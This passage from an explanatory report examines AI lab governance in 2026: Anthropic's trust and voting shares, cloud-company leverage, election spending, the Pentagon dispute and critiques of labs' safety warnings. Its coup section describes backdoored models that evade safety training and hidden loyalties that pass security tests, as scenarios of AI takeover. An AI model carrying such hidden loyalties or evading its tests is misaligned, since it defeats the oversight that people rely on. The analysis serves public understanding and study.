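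The seven founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F vote, with one vote each, so four must agree. If only three founders were left in the group, two of them could direct 50.1% of the votes in one of the most valuable companies in the world. If the founders can't form a majority, the Class F vote is split in the same way as the Class A votes. The Class F share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

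Anthropic's trust chooses most of the company's directors, and the founders normally decide who fills the other seats. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives the trust no authority over strategy or daily management. The trust also can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, and replace them if they refused.

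Amazon and Google each owned more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price, but their Class N shares have no general voting rights. Their power comes from supplying computing that Anthropic can't do without. The Tech Portal put Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with almost $70 billion due within a year. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. No matter who elected the board, if it wanted to stop selling a dangerous model, it would still have to pay these bills.

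### The case against the trust

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, concluded from a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they can overrule the trust if employees side with them. He expects the trust to take over only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the trust is weakest when it would matter most, in a dispute with popular founders whose staff support them. OpenAI's board was in roughly that position in November 2023.

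When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed "failsafe" provisions that would let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented the trust as an experiment whose design might need correcting. Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless, because Anthropic hadn't published the details that would show how easily shareholders could override it.

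The secrecy continued for at least two more years. On 7 October 2026 the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) complained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was still unpublished, as was a voting agreement that might limit whom the trust could appoint. loops thought the listing might make both public. Two weeks later *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz, still described the trust as opaque, though able to stop company decisions.

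loops also found that the trust had not been using all the power it had. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became its fourth sitting appointee in April 2026, which gave it a majority of the board. Another of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and in early October the trust still hadn't replaced him. During those months its appointees held three of the six occupied seats, and Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust may have been looking for the right person. Even so, a body whose main power is to appoint directors went about five months without a working majority, while Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and its models' break-ins were becoming public.

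The choice of trustees has drawn criticism too. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members in October were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, was one of the first trustees, but he left in 2024 for a job in government.

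This criticism is only partly fair. Trustees choose directors and don't evaluate models, so experience of running institutions may help them. Bernanke has also made decisions that markets disliked. But the directors would then need technical knowledge. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report, the board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan knows a lot about getting regulators to approve risky products, but neither man is an AI researcher.

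The board's nominating committee is also not fully independent. Because the trust elects most directors, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some of its rules, including the one requiring an independent nominating committee. The trust is meant to make the board more independent of management, but Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, where she can help choose nominees.

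Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put growing pressure on this structure. Amodei's answer, written on the day the shares began trading, was "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Public investors can't outvote him and his co-founders, but critics of the trust mostly worry about what happens if the founders themselves are wrong.

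### Signs of real power

OpenAI and Anthropic differ from the other labs more in who chooses the board than in whether anyone can replace the people who choose it.

| Lab | Who can choose most of the board | Who can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | Nobody, while they keep their votes |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Nobody, while he keeps his votes |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody, while he keeps his votes |
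| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's own directors |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees themselves |

A trust or foundation shows real power when it makes a lasting decision that managers opposed and that costs the company money. The trust's appointment of Narasimhan as a director of Anthropic isn't much of a test, because he was well liked, and Anthropic published Daniela Amodei's praise for him. It would be strong evidence of the trust's power if its directors blocked a model Amodei wanted to release, Anthropic lost customers to a rival as a result, and the same directors were still in place a year later. OpenAI's managers opposed the board's dismissal of Altman, and it cost the company money, but the decision lasted less than a week.

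OpenAI's pause in September 2026 and Anthropic's training delay in November both involved a sacrifice. But executives announced both as their own decisions, so these actions are evidence of the executives' caution. They would be evidence of independent control if minutes or testimony showed that the Foundation's committee or the trust had insisted on them.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause, which gave the trust an opportunity to resist. The company's policy called for the board to approve such changes in consultation with the trust. The trustees may have objected in private or agreed that the pledge no longer made sense. They couldn't have counted on their appointees to block the change, because those appointees were not yet a majority of the board.

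A body that never overrules anyone may still have power, because managers may drop a risky plan if they expect the directors to reject it. Outsiders would see no conflict in that case, just as they would see none if the directors approved everything. The trust could help people tell the difference by publishing, after a delay, how often it had objected to a plan and what the company did next.

The intervention by the attorneys general in 2025 is still the best example of someone forcing a frontier lab to give up a governance plan it wanted. OpenAI's leaders had proposed ending the nonprofit's control, and investors wanted a more conventional company, but after talks with the two attorneys general, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. Critics think it gave up too little, but the concession has lasted. Both attorneys general are elected, unlike the trustees and the Foundation's directors. They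 had this leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, and they have no comparable leverage over Anthropic, which was never a charity.

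## Concentrated power and wealth as critics describe them

A lab would have a great deal of power over everyone else even if its board could restrain its managers, and many critics care more about that power. Concentration of power means that a few people can make decisions that bind many, and few can check them. Critics who use the phrase about AI may mean that a handful of companies control the industry, that these companies control what anyone else can learn about the technology, that they buy influence over elected governments, or that AI could let a few people take over a country. Some also object to the founders' personal fortunes. The evidence for these claims is quite different, so a person can accept one and reject the others.

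### Who can pay for frontier AI

The economic claim is about who sets the terms on which everyone else gets AI. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) made this claim in *Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long criticised the technology industry. They recalled that in 2023 new start-ups seemed ready to disrupt the market. Two years later the main players were Microsoft, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI (backed by Microsoft) and Anthropic (backed by Amazon and Google).

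The cost of training frontier models keeps most other organisations out. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016, or roughly 80 every five years. According to Brennan and colleagues, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon expected to spend $300 billion on data centres and infrastructure in 2025, after big technology companies spent more than $180 billion in 2024.

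Cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, also invest in labs that then spend the money with them. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of it renting computers that cost the cloud company $5 billion to run. The cloud company makes $3 billion on the rental, so its stake has cost it $7 billion, while an ordinary investor would have paid $10 billion for the same stake. The cloud company has also gained a large customer that would find it hard to switch providers.

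In broad terms, Microsoft's early deal with OpenAI gave the lab computing at a fraction of the usual price. In return, the lab committed to spend billions of dollars on Microsoft's cloud and promised Microsoft a share of OpenAI's future revenue, which was 20% in 2025. When OpenAI restructured that October, it agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

Brennan and colleagues think people who never use AI also pay for it. Indiana exempts data centres from its 7% sales tax on electricity for up to 50 years. A 1,000-megawatt centre there would spend about $493 million a year on power, so the exemption would cost the state more than $1.7 billion over 50 years. Brennan and colleagues also blame data centres for a 37% rise in household electricity bills in Georgia in under two years. The Georgia example is less convincing, because the increases also helped pay for an expansion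 of the Vogtle nuclear plant that the state's regulators had approved in 2009.

Defenders of the industry reply that no company's lead is secure. Between March 2024 and March 2025, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI each led Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Epoch estimated in October 2025 that models anyone can download trailed the best models by about three months on average. In September 2025, competition from chatbots helped persuade an American judge not to make Google sell its Chrome browser, although he had found that the company held an illegal monopoly in search.

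This is a good reply to the claim that one lab controls the market, but a weaker reply to the claim about cloud companies. When the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a cheap, capable model in January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell nearly 17%, while those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. Brennan and colleagues argue that cheaper models lead people to use AI more, and those models still run on rented computers.

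Anthropic is evidence for both sides. Investors valued it at $61.5 billion when Brennan and colleagues were writing, and at about $1.1 trillion when it sold shares to the public some 17 months later. A company founded in 2021 can evidently join the giants. But Amazon and Google own large stakes in it, and it depends on their computers. So far, newcomers have had to pay incumbents like these to succeed in this market.

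### Who gets to study it

Companies can also have power over knowledge because they decide what outsiders can find out. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson measured the shift of AI research from universities to industry. About 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did by 2020. Industry built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021.

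The trend has continued. Stanford University's AI Index found that companies produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, up from about 60% the year before. Epoch estimated that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) and his co-author, the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar, describe the labs as a "Silicon Tower" where researchers use models months ahead of anything the public has. The essay cites OpenAI's estimate that its median researcher gets 3.1 days' worth of work from AI agents for each day of human labour. That estimate may be generous, since the company was measuring its own staff, but the two academics' main concern doesn't depend on it. They fear that as professors and students leave for the labs, society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what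 the labs build.

A legislature deciding whether to limit training runs may hear from a lab that the limit would be useless. If everyone qualified to check that claim works for a lab or hopes to, the legislature may have to take the lab's word.

Universities still contribute a good deal, however. Researchers at Stanford devised FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the main calculations in a language model, and direct preference optimisation, a simpler alternative to RLHF. Companies adopted both. More public money for computing would help academics do more work like this, but they would still need a lab's permission to examine its unreleased models.

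### Hao's comparison with empire

Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI since 2019, combined several of these complaints in her book *Empire of AI* (2025), which compares the labs to colonial empires. She says they take resources that aren't theirs (including writers' and artists' work), exploit labour, dominate the production of knowledge, and justify all this with a civilising mission in which a good empire has to grow strong enough to beat an evil one.

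Hao's evidence on labour is strong. Workers in Kenya labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter for such text, and Time reported in 2023 that they took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. The legal record on her claim about resources is mixed. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies of their books. But the judge in that case had already ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, so by his reasoning much of what Hao describes as taking is legal.

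The best-known criticism of the book is about water. Hao wrote that Google's planned data centre in Chile could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the roughly 88,000 people of Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. In November 2025 the blogger Andy Masley argued that this was wildly wrong and that someone had probably confused litres with cubic metres, which differ by a factor of 1,000. Hao acknowledged and corrected the mistake. It undermines one of her most memorable examples, but doesn't affect what she wrote about Kenyan wages or who controls research.

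A broader objection to the comparison with empire is that empires conquered people, whereas hundreds of millions have chosen to use ChatGPT. Hao concedes that the labs haven't matched the overt violence of colonial rule. The comparison best fits people who never made that choice, such as the authors whose books were in the pirated collections. It helps least in deciding what to do, because a colony could demand independence, while most of Hao's examples call for ordinary remedies under copyright, labour and planning law.

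### Money in the midterm elections

The labs spend fairly little on lobbying compared with large technology companies. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, about seven times its 2023 total, while Meta reported more than $24 million. Far more AI money has gone to elections.

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a network of super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) explained that the network wants a single national approach to AI with lighter regulation and borrowed its methods from the cryptocurrency industry. Its advertisements discuss immigration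 or the economy and might not mention AI.

A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favour stricter oversight. Its donors include Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to the network, on condition that the money isn't spent on elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the results of the November 2026 congressional elections, except in two of Leading the Future's races, which were still undecided.

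| Network | What it wants | Spending | Candidates it backed | Elected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light national regulation | At least $54 million | 48 | 41 |
| Public First | Stricter oversight | More than $63 million | 17 | 10 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its most famous victory was in a Democratic primary in New York in June, when it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI safety law. He lost 39% to 35%. But groups on his side spent about $15 million, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, so the race hardly shows that the bigger budget wins.

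A super PAC that spends millions to end one politician's career may also frighten legislators it never opposes into deciding that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble. In Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which monitors political spending, predicted that the money would "pay off" once the new Congress took office.

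Events since the primary suggest that voters frightened them more. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

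Money may still be enough to stop a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so an industry that persuades 41 senators can block one, even if the public and the House want it. Voters also can't punish influence they don't see. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reported that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

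Some critics remain worried despite Public First's success, because people with money in AI companies finance both networks. Candidates may end up relying on a lab's wealth whether they support or oppose regulation. This encourages fears of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Elon Musk outspent both networks, putting more than $445 million into the same elections, nearly four times their combined total, though AI is only one of his interests.

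### Anthropic and the Pentagon

People disagreed about whether Anthropic, in its dispute with the Pentagon, was restraining a government or claiming power that belongs to one. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on the US government's classified networks. Its contracts left out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use.

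Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the excluded uses and that the surveillance would be illegal, DW reported. Even if that was true, writing the exclusions down might not have settled the matter, because the two sides also disagreed over who would decide what counted as surveillance or autonomy in practice. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the Pentagon's last proposal contained legal language that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will.

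Amodei refused the terms. On 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, used two laws to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and bar its products from Pentagon contracts. Anthropic challenged his use of both laws in court.

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for the company in August. She found that officials wanted to make an example of it for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its own model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that both decisions can stand because they concerned different laws. The law before Lin required a bad motive by the company, while the majority in Washington thought the other required only that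 the government's fear be reasonable.

The appeals court majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic had noble intentions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but based its decision on the company's conduct. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the model might refuse a task in the middle of an operation. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that openly enforcing agreed restrictions wasn't the kind of threat the law was meant for, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

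One piece of evidence favours the Pentagon's view of the company. Amodei said in February that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, but the appeals court relied on evidence that the company had said one possible operation would break its terms of use. The two statements may refer to different times, but a supplier that comments on individual operations is closer to having a say in military decisions than one that only sets its terms in advance.

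A company's power to veto the government depends mostly on whether the government has another supplier. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon almost as soon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, so Anthropic lost a customer but the military still had AI. If only one company could build good enough models, the same refusal would amount to a veto over an elected government. This is one reason the number of frontier labs matters politically as well as economically.

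The government's response is harder to defend as a protection of democracy. It could have just stopped buying Claude, but it also forbade its contractors to use Anthropic's products in their work for the department, and other companies will have noticed. Varona (2026) reported in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

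The request drew support from Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians. A think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon and quoted Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). When a company calls its product a threat to the world, a government can more easily argue that no private company should control that product. In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably take the case (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

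### How a few people could seize power with AI

Some researchers who study how people seize power would welcome AI that refuses certain orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups*, a paper for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They mean future systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

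They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders and civil servants to carry out policies. If enough of them refuse, a coup fails. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. If AI can do the work of all but five of them, that chance rises to about 77%. Real officers influence one another, so these numbers are only an illustration of how much a society is protected when a coup needs many people.

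Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could remove that protection:

1. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
2. The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty. Military robots, for example, might pass every security test and later obey the person who had arranged for their hidden loyalty.
3. A few officials or executives could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and use them to plan, persuade and attack until they were strong enough to take over.

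Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three ways a plotter could use these advantages: a military coup, a takeover by a private group that builds its own AI-controlled forces, and an elected leader's use of AI to dismantle checks and balances.

There is some evidence that two of these conditions, hidden loyalty and exclusive access, are possible. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers had planted it deliberately, and it was far simpler than loyalty to a person, but a hidden instruction can evidently survive attempts to train it out. Exclusive access already exists for limited periods, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos for safety reasons. Caution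 can therefore also leave a few people with a capability that nobody else has.

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable models with several parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider. Using multiple providers would also reduce any single company's power to obstruct a government.

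These safeguards can conflict with one another and with other aims. Sharing a dangerous model with more people makes it easier to steal or misuse. Greater government oversight may restrain a lab's chief executive, but it gives more power to heads of state and officials, whom the authors also list as likely plotters. A president who could make every lab remove its models' restrictions would be better placed to attempt a coup.

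Sceptics can also point out that no army has handed most of its work to machines, and that courts, police forces and voters would have years to object. Rival labs usually catch up within months, so a plotter's exclusive advantage might not last long. Davidson answers that AI that automates its own research could improve very quickly and widen a lead before anyone reacts. Rapid copying by rivals would also be a problem, because every group that got hold of such a model could attempt a plot of its own.

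A reader of the summary objected that someone who seizes power through AI has to trust it with enormous authority and has few humans left to keep it in check, so the plotter may end up handing control to a misaligned system. If that is right, preventing coups matters even to people who fear only rogue AI, and a plotter who understood the risk would have a selfish reason to hold back.

### Private fortunes and giving them away

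People with large fortunes have some power even if they never plot to seize it. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that John D. Rockefeller's wealth had equalled about 2% of the American economy, or roughly $600 billion today. Musk already had more than that. Amodei expected AI to produce still larger fortunes, and feared that people so rich could influence policy in ways that would break democracy.

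He and his six co-founders are now examples of the problem. Their Anthropic shares were worth around $141 billion at the price in the November offering, an average of $20 billion each. Their pledge to give away 80% comes to about $113 billion from these shares alone, more than the $77 billion endowment the Gates Foundation had at the end of 2024. The founders would keep an average of around $4 billion each.

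Musk and Altman have made similar promises by signing the Giving Pledge, a public commitment by billionaires to donate at least half their wealth. Musk signed in 2012 and Altman in 2024. The organisers describe the pledge as a moral commitment, and it is not legally binding. Altman's known fortune comes mostly from investments outside OpenAI.

Some critics object even when donors keep their promises. The political philosopher Rob Reich argued in *Just Giving* (2018) that large-scale philanthropy is itself an exercise of power, because donors choose public priorities and nobody can vote them out. Taxpayers also subsidize these gifts, since Americans who donate shares to charity generally avoid tax on the gains and can deduct the gift from their income. The public has no say in how the donor's foundation uses the money.

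Reich thinks foundations can be useful to a democracy because they can finance long, risky experiments that politicians and companies avoid, and he doesn't conclude that the rich should stop giving. A founder who gives $16 billion to malaria research also does more good than one who spends it on elections, regardless of how she got the money.

The amount a donor gives away is therefore a poor guide to how much power she gives up. Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised 99% of their Facebook shares in 2015, but they put their giving under a limited liability company that they control. The company can invest in businesses and lobby as well as make grants. Anthropic's founders would likewise keep their special votes. They would give up more power by letting independent trustees spend the money, and still more by letting other shareholders outvote them.

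## Competing explanations of why the labs warn about their own technology

Many critics of the labs' power suspect that the labs' warnings help them gain it. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies rarely talk this way about something they sell. Observers have offered five main explanations: the labs believe the warnings, the warnings are good marketing, they distract from harm the labs already do, they help the labs get the regulation they want, or they come from an ideology in which people like those at the labs should steer the future.

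### The case for each explanation

People at the labs favour the first explanation. They see models before release, and many took their jobs because they were already afraid. The technology journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, also thinks people should take the warnings seriously. In *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026), he concedes that the companies are flawed messengers, because critics can reasonably accuse them of marketing, shifting blame and trying to capture regulators.

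The journalist Brian Merchant argued in a 2023 Los Angeles Times column that the warnings are marketing, and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made a similar argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). On this account, warning that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful enough to handle ordinary business tasks. The warning also does the company less harm than admitting that the product makes mistakes today. In February 2019 OpenAI said its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release in full, which brought the company a lot of attention, and it released the full model anyway nine months later.

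Bender and other researchers, including Timnit Gebru, also think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Deepak P (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that governments and corporations dominate the discussion, and that this discussion can give exploitative systems a "veneer of safety". *Brainrot* (2026) argues that addiction to AI and the loss of human skills also get too little attention while companies have so much influence over safety priorities. Legislatures have limited time, so a hearing about superintelligence leaves less of it for biased hiring software, even if nobody planned it that way.

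Some powerful people have argued that the labs' warnings are meant to frighten politicians into passing rules so expensive that only the largest labs can obey them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist, had made similar accusations against OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic two years earlier. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains why such a strategy might work. Politicians know little about the technology and want to act quickly, so they ask the experts, many of whom work for the dominant companies.

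Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer the ideological explanation. They think people at the labs believe their own warnings, but that this belief comes from a worldview in which a small, self-selected group has an enormous role in history.

Each explanation leads one to expect somewhat different behaviour.

| If the warnings are mainly | In private, staff would | Experts outside the labs would | On binding rules, the labs would | The labs' costly precautions would be |
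|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Express the same fear | Often share it | Back some rules that hurt them | Real, if limited |
| Marketing | Mostly shrug | Mostly disagree | Fight anything that reduces sales | Rare and well publicised |
| A distraction | Worry more about lawsuits and scandals | Complain of neglected harms | Prefer rules about distant dangers | Limited to distant dangers |
| A bid for helpful rules | Talk about rivals | Mostly disagree | Back rules that rivals can't afford | Things they already do |
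| Ideological | Express the same fear | Share it mainly if they move in the same circles | Back rules that leave them in charge | Real, if they keep control |

### Whether the fear is real

The fear predates the labs' products. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, slightly ahead of an engineered disease. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Evan Hubinger, who backed Coxon's warning in 2026, said in a 2022 talk that a model that thought it could kill us might well do so. Newton points out that Claude didn't exist then. Staff also say such things to each other in private chats, where they have nobody to sell to.

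Altman's record is harder to reconcile with the view that the warnings are sincere. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his September 2024 essay on the coming "Intelligence Age" doesn't mention extinction. OpenAI was then seeking billions of dollars from investors, so if frightening people raised money, he had reason to keep doing it. A cynic can reply that he needed the fear in 2015 to recruit idealists and donors for a nonprofit, and dropped it once he had a product. He may also have changed his mind. His statements fit all of these explanations, so they are weak evidence for any one of them.

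Other technology executives are better evidence against the marketing theory. In 2018, Jeff Bezos called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which has made more money from the boom than almost anyone, said in 2023 that an AI system was only "processing data". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to stop alarming people, because he feared that lawmakers would see companies like Facebook as dangerous. If warnings of extinction reliably sold AI, these men would have had good reason to give them. But their companies already had customers, and an unknown start-up might gain more from sounding dangerous than Amazon would.

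Some of the most prominent people warning about AI have little to gain commercially from doing so. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the danger. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, built his career at a university. The worry is also much older than the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that as machines became more efficient, the catastrophe of their dominance came "nearer and nearer".

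In September 2026, OpenAI's nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano to its board. That same week he said there was a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) quotes him as adding that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This would be very strange advertising, because a company that wants to look like the best steward of a dangerous technology doesn't usually let a new director say that it is failing at the job.

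Marketing therefore explains some of the labs' announcements much better than it explains what their researchers believe. GPT-2's release may well have been partly a publicity exercise, but a press office can exploit fears that the lab's scientists really have.

### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023 from the initials of seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to technology that transforms human beings or replaces them with something greater. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do the most good they can, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future. In a 2024 paper in First Monday, Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share people, money and ideas, and together drive the race to build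 AGI.

They also trace the movements to Anglo-American eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the old discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. It also says that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their builders use the language of safety "to evade accountability".

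Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers normally test a product against a defined purpose, such as whether a bridge can carry a certain load. AGI is supposed to do anything, so nobody can write a complete set of tests for it. Gebru and Torres conclude that people who care about safety should build systems for specific tasks. Many safety researchers would accept the premise but conclude that somebody must learn how to make general systems safe, because companies will build them anyway.

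The labs have social ties to movements concerned with advanced AI, and might not exist in their present form without them. DeepMind's founders met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who has given millions of dollars to research on extinction risks, led Anthropic's first investment round. Most of the money in its second round came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then effective altruism's most famous donor and is now in prison for fraud.

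The history of eugenics is less useful for explaining the warnings. A belief can have disreputable origins and still be true, and most people who fear AI have probably never read Huxley. Globaia, which turned the paper into a guide for general readers, notes that not everyone associated with these movements holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them.

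A bigger difficulty is that the category includes people who want opposite things. Effective accelerationists want to build AI as fast as possible and ridicule the warnings. Torres has answered that they and the effective altruists have more or less the same vision of the future. Even if that is true, the ideology can't be what produces the warnings, because only one of the two camps issues them. The ideology does explain why both camps think AGI would matter so much, and perhaps why many of their members want to be present when it arrives.

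In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors studied a narrower group. They describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. Their example of a typical member is a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at a technology company to reduce the risk, and still reads them in the evening. The community's ideas also spread to journalists and politicians, and Bankman-Fried's foundation sped up that spread in 2022 by funding many of the community's projects.

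This account helps explain how the fear spreads, and it weakens one argument for taking the fear seriously. Agreement among 50 researchers would be impressive if they had reached their view separately, but if they all read the same forum at the age of 20, it might be worth little more than the opinion of the few people who wrote the posts. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that the field escaped some of academia's problems by building its own institutions outside universities, but may have lost some of academia's strengths too. Ahmed goes further in the interview *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency*, describing a community that keeps reproducing its own sense of emergency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China.

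Climate scientists also share journals, conferences and values, yet their agreement is still good evidence. The weight of such agreement depends on whether the community's claims can fail a test. Forecasts of AI capabilities can be tested, but the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone mostly can't be until it is too late, so the social origins of that belief deserve more scrutiny. Hinton and Bengio are useful cases because they spent decades building neural networks before they came to share the community's fears.

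### What the labs have done about binding rules

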